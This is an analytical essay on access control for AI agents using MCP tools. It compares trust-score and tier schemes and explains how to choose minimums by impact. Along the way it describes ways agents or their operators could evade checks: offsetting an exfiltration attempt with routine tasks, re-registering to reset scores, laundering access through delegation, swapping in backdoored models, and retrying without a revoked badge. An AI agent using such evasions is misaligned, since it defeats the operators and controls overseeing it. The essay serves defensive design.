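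A weighted average lets good results in one area hide bad ones in another. Suppose, as the weights suggest, that the total is 1,000 times the weighted sum and that every measure starts at 0.5. An agent tries to send data outside its permitted boundary. Its security posture drops from 0.5 to 0.45, which costs it 12.5 points and leaves it with 487.5. It then completes one ordinary task, which Microsoft counts towards both policy compliance and output quality. Each rises to 0.55, adding 22.5 points in total. The agent now has 510 points, more than before it tried to send the data out. (A separate monitor suspends an agent for 15 minutes after ten attempts to use capabilities it lacks, but one attempt doesn't trigger it.)

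Amazon's cloud division addresses this problem directly in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 accuracy + 0.20 safety + 0.20 consistency + 0.20 compliance + 0.15 efficiency.

An agent that scores 40 for safety and 90 on every other measure gets a total of 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 90 = 80. That puts it in T3, the "trusted" tier (71 to 90), where agents can execute and modify things. Even an agent that scored zero for safety would get 80 if its other scores were perfect. AWS therefore sets a separate floor for safety and demotes an agent as soon as its safety score falls below it, whatever its total. Much of the protection depends on where that floor is, but AWS doesn't give a value.

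Promotion is slower than demotion because an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. It loses its current tier only when its score falls below the bottom of that tier. This gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. T4, which gives full access, begins at 91, so an agent needs at least 96 to enter it. If operators reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety measure cannot exceed 70 and its total cannot exceed 94, which is too low to enter T4. An agent already in T4 could stay there with 94, unless the safety floor is above 70.

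AWS starts every agent in T1, which permits only reading and listing. The example company doesn't let unknown agents read its contracts at all, but the AWS pattern is for a company's own agents, whose reasoning and results the company can inspect. An agent in T1 has no track record, but the company knows whose it is. An outside agent would have to prove its identity before a score like this could mean much. AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no trial showing that agents with higher scores do less harm.

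### Criteria, scores and a pair of minimums

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also known as SP 800-207, distinguishes criteria-based rules, which require a request to meet every condition on a list, from score-based rules, which weigh evidence from several sources and compare the result with a threshold. CapiscIO's levels are criteria-based, and the Microsoft and AWS totals are score-based. Designers also choose whether to judge each request alone or in light of recent ones. In NIST's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and a system that tracks earlier requests can raise an alarm when the number passes 100.

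Criteria are easier to explain than scores, and failing one is harder to offset with strengths elsewhere. An operator whose agent fails a domain check knows what to fix, but a total of 596 points when 600 are needed gives little idea of what to fix. However, a score can drop when a vetted agent starts behaving badly, long before anyone repeats the vetting. AWS's safety floor is in effect a criterion added to a score because the score alone produced the wrong result.

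Identity and behaviour can also be rated separately. The IETF Internet-Draft *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) gives each agent an identity tier from 1 (best) to 3 and a behaviour score between 0 and 1. A Tier 2 agent, whose organisation vouches for it without cryptographic proof, counts as unverified even if its behaviour score is excellent. Tier 3 is for unregistered agents, which must stay in development environments.

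A server can then set two minimums for its contracts, say Tier 1 and a score of 0.8. This avoids ranking a year of good behaviour against a contract, which Farley's ladder requires. But the server can no longer put all agents in a single order, and the left half of the access rule becomes two comparisons.

An agent can qualify for Tier 1 through a domain check, an entry in a public log, or a domain check combined with proof of control over a blockchain address. In the May version of the IETF draft, anyone with access to the log can verify an agent that qualified through it, even if the agent has no domain. A log entry is good evidence that an identity document existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but it is much weaker evidence of who wrote the document.

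### New agents and discarded identities

An agent's track record is useful only if the agent has to keep the same identity. Two older results show why this is hard to ensure when new identities can be created freely.

Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pretend to be many, except under unrealistic assumptions such as every participant having similar computing resources. An operator with 20 keys can run 20 apparently separate agents and have them vouch for one another.

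Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the opposite trick, in which somebody misbehaves and then comes back under a new name. They modelled a repeated game in which players could do this freely. Cooperation could survive if established players treated newcomers badly until they had "paid their dues", and no other arrangement did substantially better. Honest newcomers were treated badly too, because nobody could tell them apart from returning cheats.

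An operator gains by giving a scored agent a new identity whenever the agent's score is below the starting score, unless getting one is more trouble or expense than the lost points are worth. Microsoft's trust server starts agents at 500 and, by default, also requires 500. If a failure takes away 20 points, an agent that fails its first task drops to 480 and no longer passes. Its operator could register it again, and it would pass immediately. AWS starts agents in the lowest tier, so their operators have no such reason to register them again.

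Starting every agent in the lowest tier is the simplest reply, and Friedman and Resnick's model supports it. But an agent can't build a record without something to do. In the example company, an unknown agent can search only the public help articles, and a thousand harmless searches are weak evidence of how it would treat a contract. Starting agents in the lowest tier also doesn't stop a patient attacker, such as Ramil and colleagues' model-swapping operator.

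Making an identity harder to get, through a fee or vetting, also helps. Friedman and Resnick noted that entry fees keep out honest people who cannot afford them. For a company, the usual problem is that an identity costs too little. Carroll's $177 would deter someone running thousands of fake agents, but would hardly deter someone who expects to sell a customer database.

Friedman and Resnick's most ambitious proposal was to have a trusted intermediary give each person one pseudonym that they could never replace. This needs to be adapted for agents, because one operator may have good reasons to run a thousand of them. The record of conduct could belong to the operator, so that misconduct by one agent lowers the standing of the rest. A company could use Microsoft's agent registry for this, since it already has fields for a human sponsor's email address and for whether anyone has verified the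 sponsor. However, one faulty agent could then stop all of an operator's business with the company.

The example company avoids most of this by keeping its own register. An attacker gains nothing by creating twenty new keys if a person has to approve each one. This works as long as the company has few enough partners to check by hand.

### What could count as evidence

Farley gives two examples of evidence for the evidenced tier. One is the result of an "arena battle", a contest between two agents in a category such as creative writing. Winning one is little reason to trust an agent with contracts. The other is a record of restraint, which shows that an agent encountered a restricted tool. If the server's policy stopped the agent, the record is evidence that the agent tried to use the tool. The record is more encouraging if the agent declined by itself, but an operator could quickly stage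 a large number of such refusals.

The number of records therefore matters less than who signed them. Under Farley's rules, evidence counts as independent only if an outside authority signed it with a key that the checking party obtained separately. The checking party also needs reason to believe that whoever signed the record doesn't control that key. Otherwise, the record's signer could invent an authority and corroborate itself. Even a genuine statement from an outside authority may be old or about something else, and a signer can attach the same statement to many records.

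Audits and tests are a more direct source of evidence. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that tests agents' claimed capabilities and security, so that nobody has to rely on an agent's description of itself. The registry would store compact commitments to the results on a blockchain and keep reputations and other changeable data on ordinary servers. The blockchain can show that nobody altered a result afterwards, but the value of the result depends on the test and the tester. A capability test is also a poor guide to an agent's restraint, and an agent that is very good at querying databases can do more damage.

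Test results can also go out of date as soon as the operator changes the model or the prompt. AWS reruns a fixed set of tests whenever someone changes an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. Some of the tests contain attacks, and one unauthorised tool call in any of these blocks the new version. AWS also mixes tests with known correct behaviour into a small share of live traffic. A company can run these checks on its own agents, but for another operator's agents it has to rely on whatever signed results the operator or an auditor provides.

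Attestation could link those results to the agent requesting a file. A secure processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The server can then check that the hash matches the version an auditor tested. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, considers this the strongest practical proof that an agent ran the code it declared, but notes that most hosted model services don't offer it. An attested agent can still acquire new tools while it runs, and the server has to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the auditor's judgement that this version behaves well.

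Where the hardware isn't available, Zhou suggests replaying some of the agent's past work. A checker runs the declared model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose an operator has swapped in another model, and its outputs would fail the comparison on a share ε of requests. It passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. If it does pass them all, the checker can conclude with confidence 1 − α that

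ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With 50 checks and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 9 per cent. That is enough to catch an operator who has switched to a cheaper model for every request. It is much less useful against a model that misbehaves on one request in a thousand, which would pass all 50 checks 95 per cent of the time.

Zhou's experiments were more encouraging than this calculation suggests. Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and replay detected at least 90 per cent of the substitutions in every configuration tested. The training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so the checks could detect a substitution without including the secret trigger. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods might leave ordinary answers unchanged.

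Honest agents can also fail a replay, since many models don't give the same answer twice. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, with the setting for random variation at zero, and measured the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169. The threshold that best separated the same model from a different one was 0.146, so many honest runs of Kimi would presumably fail. Under Zhou's scheme, an agent that makes no commitment to repeatable output drops one tier, so an operator's choice of model could lower its agent's tier without any suspicion of misconduct.

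### When one agent acts for another

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. Suppose agent C, which is signed-known, asks an unknown agent D to summarise the company's contracts. If D could use C's tier, any agent could get past the minimum tier by working for an agent in a higher one.

AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier in the chain:

tier(chain) = min(tier(C), tier(D), …).

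D's attempt to read the contracts therefore counts as unknown, and the server refuses it. The same rule applies when a low-ranking agent asks a high-ranking one to act for it. The rule works only if the server can see the chain. If C receives D's request and signs it as its own, the server sees a request from a signed-known agent. The rule also doesn't stop C from reading the contracts itself and passing the text to D.

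Zhou's system, A2Auth, writes the limits into the agents' certificates. A person or organisation stands at the top and issues a certificate to an agent, which can issue certificates to agents below it. Each certificate sets the most sensitive tier of credentials the agent can reach, how many further levels of delegation it may allow, which models it may use and how often it may make requests. No certificate can be more generous than its parent on any of these points, and the permitted depth must shrink at every step. An agent allowed two further levels can create an agent allowed one, which can create an agent allowed none. (The tiers run from T0, the most sensitive and reserved for humans, to T3. Software that compared the bare numbers would get the limits backwards.)

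A server can check such a chain from the signatures, without looking up a score for each agent. But a certificate reflects a decision made when it was issued, so A2Auth depends on somebody revoking it when an agent is demoted. AWS's software looks up the agent's current tier on every call, so a demotion takes effect at once.

Each A2Auth certificate also contains a hash of the names, versions, permissions and code hashes of all the agent's tools. When the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if the two hashes differ. If an agent certified to write and test code later installs a web browser, it loses access until somebody approves the new set of tools. Ordinary credentials would stay valid after such a change.

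For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change the code without changing the hash. Some tools are also so general that listing them reveals little about what an agent will do with them. As Zhou points out, recording that an agent can execute code doesn't predict what code it will execute. The server may also have to rely on an outside agent's own report of its tools, and a dishonest agent could send the approved list and use other tools.

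Zhou tested A2Auth for speed and against staged attacks. On an Apple M2 computer, verifying a chain of five certificates took 0.16 milliseconds. All the checks and logging for one tool call took about 0.62 milliseconds, while a typical call itself takes 50 to 500. In a pipeline of five agents that used real Claude models, A2Auth detected all seven attacks, including an added tool, an agent without a valid certificate chain and a delegation that went too deep. Two comparison systems, one using OAuth and the other using standard activity logs, detected none of them. A2Auth raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

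These results show that the software works as designed with little overhead, but not how it would fare against an attacker who knows the design, because Zhou chose attacks that correspond to its checks. Nine further scenarios were automated tests of the algorithms, which Zhou says don't measure resistance to real attackers. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the people and organisations at the top of the tree, whose certificates everything below depends on.

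Two of the staged attacks concerned the agent's model. In one, the agent used a different Claude model from the one named on its certificate, and the certificate check detected the mismatch. In the other, the certificate and model name were correct, but the agent replaced the model's output with text the attacker had chosen. Every certificate check passed, and only a replay after the run revealed the substitution. By then, an agent with access to contracts could already have read them.

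## Which minimum to set for file reads and database queries

Whoever runs the server has to choose the minimum tier an agent needs to use each tool. Published examples differ most on the minimum for tools that only read data.

### Sample minimums

AWS's pattern is among the more generous, letting an agent in T1, the lowest tier, read and list from its first day, though the agent sees only two tools. The sample policy in *protect-mcp* lets any caller use a tool named `read_tool` up to 100 times an hour and sets a minimum of signed-known for `admin_tool`. Another sample from ScopeBlind allows `file_read` 30 times a minute and denies `db_write`. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a proxy for MCP servers, calls read-only tools "generally safe to allow by default" in *evidence.audit*, its catalogue page for a tool of that name.

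CapiscIO and Microsoft set higher minimums. In CapiscIO's example, reading a database requires level 2, which means the agent's operator must have shown that it controls a web domain, and writing requires level 3. Microsoft's guide sets up a tool for read-only queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. To use it, an agent needs a capability named `use:sql` and a score of at least 600, compared with the server's default minimum of 400. A new agent starts at 500, so it has to raise its score before it can query the database.

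| System | To read | To do something riskier | Weakest caller that can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | T1 | T2 to write | One of the company's own agents, on its first day |
| *protect-mcp* | Any caller | Signed-known for an admin tool | An anonymous program |
| CapiscIO | Level 2 | Level 3 to write | An agent whose operator controls a domain |
| Microsoft | 600 and `use:sql` | 800 and `fs_write` to write files | An agent that has gained 100 points |

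Some of this disagreement is about who is calling, since AWS's pattern is for a company's own agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) similarly requires every agent to have a verified identity before it can reach anything, even at the lowest level, "Intern", which can only read. CapiscIO's *RFC-006* (2026), by contrast, lets a server accept anonymous callers under a restrictive policy, so it would allow the example company's open help pages.

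These are also samples from documentation, which mainly show how to write a policy. `read_tool` and `read_database` aren't connected to any particular data, and the vendors offer no evidence that their numbers work better than others.

### What a read can damage

The case for open reading is that a read doesn't change the data. If an agent misunderstands a table of orders, someone can correct its report, but if it deletes the table, it may stop the business. Read-only access also lets a company watch a new agent before it can break anything. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that had narrowly avoided an incident involving an automated workflow with too many privileges. The team limited its next agent to reading for two weeks and reviewed everything it produced before allowing it to propose fixes.

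The same framework lists the possible damage from an Intern agent as "information disclosure, incorrect analysis, or resource consumption", and rates this risk the lowest of its four levels. Caution is still warranted for a folder of contracts, because disclosure is the owner's main risk.

Disclosure is also harder to reverse than a bad write. AWS's software records the existing state before each action so that operators can recover from mistakes, for example by restoring an overwritten price list. Restoring data doesn't undo a leak, because someone else still has a copy. A company can replace a leaked password or cancel a card, but it can't take back prices that a competitor has seen.

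Ranking reads below writes makes sense if the main worry is damage to the data, but the read/write distinction is the wrong place to start if the worry is who sees it. An agent that reads the payroll does more harm than one that adds a comment to a public help article.

### What names and labels leave out

The simplest way to set minimums for hundreds of tools is to sort them by name. Fabric, a vendor of controls for MCP, does this automatically. It treats tools whose names begin with `list_`, `get_`, `search_` or `query_` as reads, and those beginning with `create_`, `delete_` or `run_` as writes. It sensibly treats any name it doesn't recognise as a write. But if the example company renamed `query_orders` to `run_order_query`, Fabric would reclassify it from a read to a write even though its code hadn't changed.

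A tool's name can also misdescribe what its code permits. The `read_database` function in CapiscIO's example passes any query text straight to the database, without restricting it to reads. If the function's database account can also write, a level 2 agent could delete data through the read tool, bypassing the level 3 minimum on the write tool. A read-only account would prevent that.

Even a query that begins with `SELECT`, SQL's command for fetching data, can change data. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows, and `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` uses up an invoice number each time it runs. An inefficient `SELECT` over a large table can also slow the database for everyone else.

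The bigger problem is that one tool can reach many kinds of data. Microsoft's sample call runs `SELECT count(*) FROM users`, which counts the users. The tool takes its query as free text, so an agent with the same score could send `SELECT * FROM users` to request everything in the table. Unless the code behind the tool blocks the second query, a single minimum has to cover both, and one strict enough for the full table is needlessly strict for the count.

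CapiscIO's specification requires a server to base its decision on the agent's identity, the tool's name, the action and the policy. It doesn't require the server to consider the call's arguments, which would show the table or file requested. A company could write a policy that uses them, but a server that does only what the specification requires would treat a call the same way whichever table or file it requested.

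An MCP server can label a tool `readOnlyHint: true`, meaning that the tool doesn't modify its environment. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients most often use such labels to help decide whether to ask the user for confirmation before a call. If the label is missing, the client should assume that the tool can modify its environment, though clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

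A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat the label as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied it. When reviewing the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust.

The example company runs the server, so it knows whether its labels are true. But even a true label doesn't help it choose a minimum trust tier. A tool that searches public help articles and a tool that prints the payroll would both be labeled read-only. The label describes what a tool does to the data, but the company needs to decide who should see that data.

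Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed sensitivity labels, which Model Context Protocol still listed as a draft in spring 2026. The protocol's blog post suggests that if any proposed label is useful only when it is true, whatever depends on it belongs in the authorization layer or another part of the system that can enforce it. A minimum tier fails if the sensitivity rating behind it is false, so by that reasoning the company should keep the rating in its own policy.

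Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a registry of vetted servers could check each server's source code to confirm that tools marked read-only really are. That would make the labels more reliable but would take more work. PolicyLayer tracks 44,603 MCP servers with more than 515,000 tools, far too many to examine by hand. Its page for `evidence.audit` rates the tool as low risk based on the tool's name and description, and recommends allowing it. The same page gives the server that supplied the description a grade of F and marks its identity as unverified.

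### Choosing a minimum by impact

A better starting point is the harm that would follow if the wrong agent got the data. NIST uses this approach to choose assurance levels for people who log in to government services. Under its *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organisation describes the service, assesses the impact of an impostor getting in, selects a level to match, adjusts it, and keeps reviewing the result.

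The adaptation to agents is not NIST's. NIST states that its guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on someone's behalf. Some of its requirements would also make no sense for software, since the highest level of identity proofing involves a face-to-face session and a biometric such as a fingerprint. The reasoning carries over more easily than the controls do. For an MCP server, it might go like this:

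1. List what each tool can return and which groups of agents would use it. If one tool returns data of very different kinds, split it.
2. Imagine that an impostor gets in as a member of each group. Rate the harm to the company, its customers and anyone else affected.
3. Combine the ratings into one for each tool and group.
4. Choose the lowest tier whose checks are strong enough for that rating.
5. Find out whom the minimum would keep out, and adjust it or add other safeguards. Write down the reasons and revisit them when the data or the tool changes.

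In step 2, NIST requires the organisation to consider at least five categories of harm: damage to its work, damage to its reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial harm, and harm to safety or the environment. An impact is low if the expected effect is limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The organisation can also record that there is no impact.

For step 3, NIST allows either a weighted average or the "high-water mark", which is simply the highest rating in any category. The choice can change the result. Suppose that a leak of payment records would have a high impact on information and finances, a moderate one on reputation, a low one on the company's work and none on safety. Counting none as 0 and high as 3, the plain average is

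(3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.8,

which rounds to moderate. The high-water mark is high. An average lets the absence of physical danger offset the loss of people's card details, so the high-water mark is the better choice for sensitive data.

NIST then matches low, moderate and high impact with its first, second and third levels. It describes the second level of identity proofing as suited to users who can view other people's personal information, and the third as suited to users who can access large sets of sensitive data. So the amount of data a tool can return matters as well as the kind.

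This method covers only harm that better identification could prevent, which is the harm an impostor would do. A properly identified agent can still leak what it reads, by mistake or because of prompt injection, and raising the minimum does little to prevent that. So a high rating is a reason to return less data as well as to demand more proof of identity.

### Splitting `query_orders`

The example company has one tool, `query_orders`, with a minimum of signed-known. Its database holds monthly order totals, customers' addresses and payment records, and an agent with permission to use the tool can ask for any of them. The company could replace it with three narrower tools and rate each one:

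| Tool | Information | Finances | Reputation | Work | Safety | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order_totals` | Low | Low | Low | None | None | Low |
| `delivery_address` | Moderate | Low | Moderate | None | Low | Moderate |
| `payment_records` | High | High | Moderate | Low | None | High |

These ratings are judgements about one imaginary company, and another company might reasonably differ, even about a database column with the same heading. An address is only modestly sensitive for most customers of a furniture shop. But if a charity sends parcels to people hiding from violent partners, a leaked address could get someone killed, so both the safety rating and the overall rating would be high.

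`order_totals` returns the number and value of orders in a given month. A competitor would like to see the figures, but the harm would be limited. The tool should accept only a month. If it let agents filter customers freely, an agent could ask for the total spent by all 1,000 customers, then by everyone except Ms Jones, and subtract. Answers of £84,200 and £84,050 would reveal that she spent £150.

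`delivery_address` takes an order number and returns one address. If it could return the whole list at once, its profile would be closer to NIST's third level than its second. Returning one address at a time is safer only if the company also limits the number of calls. ScopeBlind's two samples set limits of 30 calls a minute and 100 calls an hour. If the company has 50,000 customers and its order numbers are easy to guess, an agent would need about 28 hours to collect every address at the first limit and about three weeks at the second, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

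`payment_records` returns what a customer paid, how, and with which card or account. A thief could use these details directly, and an accountant's agent might need thousands of them. (If the accountant can work without card numbers, the company should leave them out and rate the tool again.)

On CapiscIO's ladder, a low rating suggests a minimum of roughly level 1 (a registered account), a moderate rating level 2 (a verified domain) and a high rating level 3 (a verified organisation). By that measure, CapiscIO's sample minimum of level 2 for every database read would be a little strict for the totals, about right for the addresses and too low for the payments.

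The example company has only two tiers, and a person already approves each key in the higher one, signed-known. That seems enough for the totals and the addresses. For the payments, the company could add a third tier called "contracted", for signed-known agents whose operators have signed an agreement about customer data and proved that they are registered businesses. It could instead decide that no outside agent needs payment records and offer no tool for reading them.

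| Tool | Minimum tier | Who gets permission |
|---|---|---|
| `search_help` | Unknown | Everyone |
| `order_totals` | Signed-known | The firm that prepares sales reports |
| `delivery_address` | Signed-known | The courier, for its own deliveries |
| `payment_records` | Contracted | The accountant |

`read_file` needs the same treatment, because a folder of contracts might hold a standard office lease next to the agreement for an unannounced merger. Splitting a folder is often easier than splitting a database, since the company can move the sensitive files to a separate folder with its own minimum. But someone has to know which files are sensitive, and people put files in the wrong place. Setting a high minimum for any file that nobody has classified would at least mean that a mistake causes inconvenience rather than a leak.

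`order_totals` and `delivery_address` have the same minimum despite their different ratings. Separating them was still worthwhile because the company can now give the reporting firm's agent the totals without the addresses.

### One ladder and many duties

A ladder of tiers has an obvious weakness. Suppose that the company also stores staff files. Its dispatch agent should see orders but not staff files, and its payroll agent should see staff files but not orders. No pair of minimums can arrange this. If the company sets the minimum for staff files at or above the one for orders, every agent that qualifies for staff files also qualifies for orders. That lets the payroll agent see orders. If the company reverses the two minimums, the dispatch agent can see staff files. In general, if *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂, then

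{agents with tier ≥ *m*₂} ⊆ {agents with tier ≥ *m*₁}.

Ranked trust tiers always produce groups of agents that fit inside one another, so adding more tiers doesn't help when a company needs groups that don't overlap, as companies often do.

In Fabric, permission to write to a service also covers reading from it, which is a small ladder of this kind. This is convenient for an agent that edits documents, but it would also let an agent that only submits a customer's complaint read every other customer's complaints.

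The usual reply is to combine a minimum tier with specific permissions, as in the two halves of the rule at the start. Microsoft's SQL tool checks both a score and a capability. In version 0.32 of *protect-mcp*, an administrator can supply a policy in Cedar, a language for writing access rules, along with the older policy file. A call then needs a permit under the Cedar policy and must also meet the tool's minimum tier. The permissions still have to be narrow enough. Microsoft's `use:sql` lets an agent use the SQL tool, but the company in the example would need something more like "read delivery addresses".

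If the company keeps a list, by key, of every agent allowed to read its payment records, an unknown agent can't be on it, so checking the agent's tier adds nothing.

A minimum tier adds little for a company with three partners and four tools, which can name each agent's key in its permissions. It becomes more useful when permissions don't name individual keys. For example, a company might give permission to "our courier's agents" and use a registry to identify them. The minimum tier then sets how strongly an agent must prove that it is one of those agents.

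A minimum tier also guards against mistakes in setting permissions. A company with 40 agents and 25 sets of data has 1,000 permissions to get right. If an administrator accidentally gives everyone access to the payment records, a minimum tier of "contracted" still keeps out every agent below it. Setting 25 minimums takes less work than setting 1,000 permissions, and people can review the minimums more often. But a minimum won't stop the courier's agent from reading the payroll if an administrator mistakenly gives it access and the courier's tier is high enough.

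### Who a minimum keeps out

Requiring an identity burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A person might want an agent to ask a clinic about a test, or a tax office about a penalty, without leaving a name. A student who writes an agent at home may have no domain and almost certainly has no registered company. If servers required CapiscIO's level 3 for their useful tools, that student would have to form a company before the agent could use them.

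Signatures also make agents easier to track. If an agent signs every request with the same key, two companies that compare their logs can see that the same agent visited both and piece together what its user was doing. An agent can avoid this by using a separate key for each company, but then each company has to decide from scratch whether to recognise it.

NIST says an organisation must assess the risk of excluding people before it chooses a level, including legitimate users who can't get in and those who give up because the process is too frustrating. NIST also recommends tracking how many people fail identity proofing and how many abandon it. A company could do the same for agents by counting the operators who start to register a key and never finish, though this would miss those who read the requirements and never started.

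A strict minimum can also lead agents to get the same data another way. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside the user's own browser or app. These agents look like ordinary logged-in customers, and the service may not be able to tell that software is doing the clicking. If the company's MCP server refuses a customer's agent, the agent may fetch the same order through the website, where no minimum tier applies and the company learns less about who is calling.

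Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital who writes mainly about public services, includes a flow chart with the rule "No signature, no entry". He also expects many agents to carry no credentials, and for those he proposes limiting the action itself, for example with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the person.

For reads, the company could offer a `my_orders` tool that requires the customer to log in and returns only that customer's orders. The agent could be in the unknown tier, because permission comes from the customer and the harm from a mistake is mostly limited to one person's records. NIST's method supports this because it rates each group of users separately. In its example of a payment system, guests without accounts may need weaker checks than the system's overall rating suggests. The company would still want a strong login, because otherwise an impostor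 could collect customers' records one account at a time.

Public data should have no identity requirement. `search_help` already works this way. Rate limits can protect the server from overload, although limiting anonymous callers fairly is difficult when one program can make requests under many identities.

The power of registries is harder to deal with. If thousands of servers rely on one registry and it drops an agent, perhaps by mistake or over an unpaid bill, the agent loses access to all of them. CapiscIO's level 4 includes a legal agreement with CapiscIO itself, so any server that sets that minimum gives one private company a veto over its callers. A registry that also checks tools' labels, as Stacklok suggests, would influence both sides of the comparison.

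A server can reduce this dependence by accepting several registries and keeping a register of its own for agents that none of them will list. The drawback is that an impostor needs to fool only one of them. If each of five registries wrongly accepts 1 per cent of impostors, and their mistakes are independent, an impostor who tries all five gets through with probability

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

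A single careless registry can raise this risk considerably. The company could accept any of the five registries for order totals but only the two strictest for payment records, so that small developers' agents could still get access where the harm would be limited.

Selective disclosure would let an agent prove one fact about its operator and keep the rest private. For example, a registry might sign a statement that the operator has passed an organisation check, without naming the operator. In the closest arrangement in NIST's guidelines, a person, rather than an agent, keeps signed facts in a digital wallet and presents them to a service, which can decide whether to grant access based on a pseudonym and an assurance level.

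An anonymous proof that an agent's operator has been vetted would keep the operator's name from companies that don't need it, but it would also make vetting much less useful. The company could no longer call the operator when something went wrong, and it couldn't tell whether a new pseudonym belonged to someone it had already banned. The registry could agree to reveal the name after serious misconduct, but it would then decide what counts as serious, which would give it more power. An anonymous proof may be enough for order totals, but the company has good reason to insist on a name for payment records.

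## How the minimum is enforced

Each agent now has a tier and each tool has a minimum. The company's server must compare them on every call, before the tool runs. The component that allows or blocks the call is the enforcement point, and it can work like this:

```
decide(call):
    try:
        if the call has no credential:
            agent = anonymous
            tier  = unknown
        else:
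            agent = verify(credential)          # invalid or revoked: error
            tier  = register.tier(agent)        # key not listed: unknown
        minimum = policy.minimum(tool, data)    # no entry: highest tier
        ok = rank(tier) >= rank(minimum)
             and permitted(agent, action, tool, data)
    on any error:
        ok = false
    record(call, ok)                            # cannot record: stop here
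    if ok: run the tool, else: refuse
```

The function `rank` turns a tier's name into a number, using a list that the developer has to write by hand. In alphabetical order, Farley's four tiers are evidenced, privileged, signed-known and unknown, so a server that compared the names as text would rank unknown, the tier for anonymous callers, highest. CapiscIO stores its levels as text and requires servers to compare them through a fixed table. One reason for using text is that some programming languages treat the number 0 as "false", so carelessly written code can treat level 0 as a missing level.

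### The order of the checks

An agent has to pass both the tier check and the permission check, so their order doesn't change who gets in, but it does change what a refused agent learns. If the server tells an agent below the minimum tier that it has no permission to read `merger.pdf`, the agent learns that the file exists. It's safer to check the tier first and refuse every agent below the minimum with the same message, before looking for the file.

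Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, has the gateway check that a tool exists before it checks the caller's score, so a stranger can find tools by guessing names. In Microsoft's guide to the toolkit, a sample refusal reads "Insufficient trust score: 700 < 800". These numbers help an honest operator, but they also show an attacker how many more points are needed. The company could put the numbers in its own log and send them only to agents it knows.

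The server also has to check that it trusts a badge's issuer before fetching the issuer's key. A CapiscIO badge names its issuer by web address, and the server may fetch the public key from there. If it did so before consulting its list of trusted issuers, an attacker could name an address on the company's internal network as the issuer and make the server send requests to it. CapiscIO's *RFC-002* forbids fetching the key first in a note to step 4 of its verification procedure. But the issuer check appears in step 6, so a developer who followed only the order of the steps would fetch the key too early.

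Rate limits are harder to place. Microsoft's proxy checks them last, after the score and the agent's capabilities, so refused calls don't count toward the limit and an attacker can keep guessing. pkgstats' *mcp trust guard*, a listing for a small open-source package, describes the opposite order. The package counts each call against the caller's name in a header before looking up the score, so anyone can use up another agent's allowance by entering that agent's name. A company can avoid both problems with a loose limit for each network address before verification and a tighter one for each verified agent afterwards.

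Microsoft's guide puts the rate-limit check before human approval of a sensitive call, but its specification puts human approval first. Under the specification's order, an agent that has reached its rate limit can keep sending approval requests, and a tired person may eventually approve one.

### Why errors must deny

Any step can fail. The registry may be offline, the policy file may contain a typo, or a malformed badge may crash the code that reads it. An attacker can cause some of these failures, so a server that allowed calls after an error would let the attacker bypass the check. CapiscIO and Microsoft require their software to "fail closed", which means denying the call when a check doesn't finish.

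If servers fail closed, an outage at the registry can shut out every honest agent that depends on it. As a compromise, CapiscIO treats levels differently when a server's copy of the revocation list is more than five minutes old and the server can't get a new one. By default, the server must reject badges at levels 2 to 4, but it may accept levels 0 and 1. A revoked level 1 badge could therefore work during an outage until it expired. That may be tolerable for monthly order totals, but it's another reason not to let level 1 agents read payment records.

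Two entries in Microsoft's table of fail-closed behaviour describe checks that fail open. When the service that lists known software flaws is unreachable, the toolkit returns an empty list, which looks the same as a clean result. When the toolkit is unable to compare a tool's description with the saved version, it saves the current description as the new reference and reports no change. Microsoft probably intended this for the first time the toolkit is used with a tool, when there is no saved version. If other failures had the same effect, though, the toolkit would accept a tampered description as genuine.

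Some software also allows everything by default. *protect-mcp* starts in "shadow mode", which logs each tool call and lets it through. This is a sensible way to find out what a new policy would break, but the administrator has to add `--enforce` before any minimum takes effect.

### Coming back without a badge

Under CapiscIO's *RFC-006*, a server must verify a badge's signature, dates, revocation status and issuer, and reject the call if any check fails. If the caller presents no badge, the server may still accept the call with "reduced assurance", for example as an anonymous request. An agent with a revoked badge can therefore try again without it.

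Let *A*(*x*) be the set of calls that the server allows when a caller presents credential *x*. Since the caller can always choose to present nothing, it can really make any call in

*A*(*x*) ∪ *A*(none).

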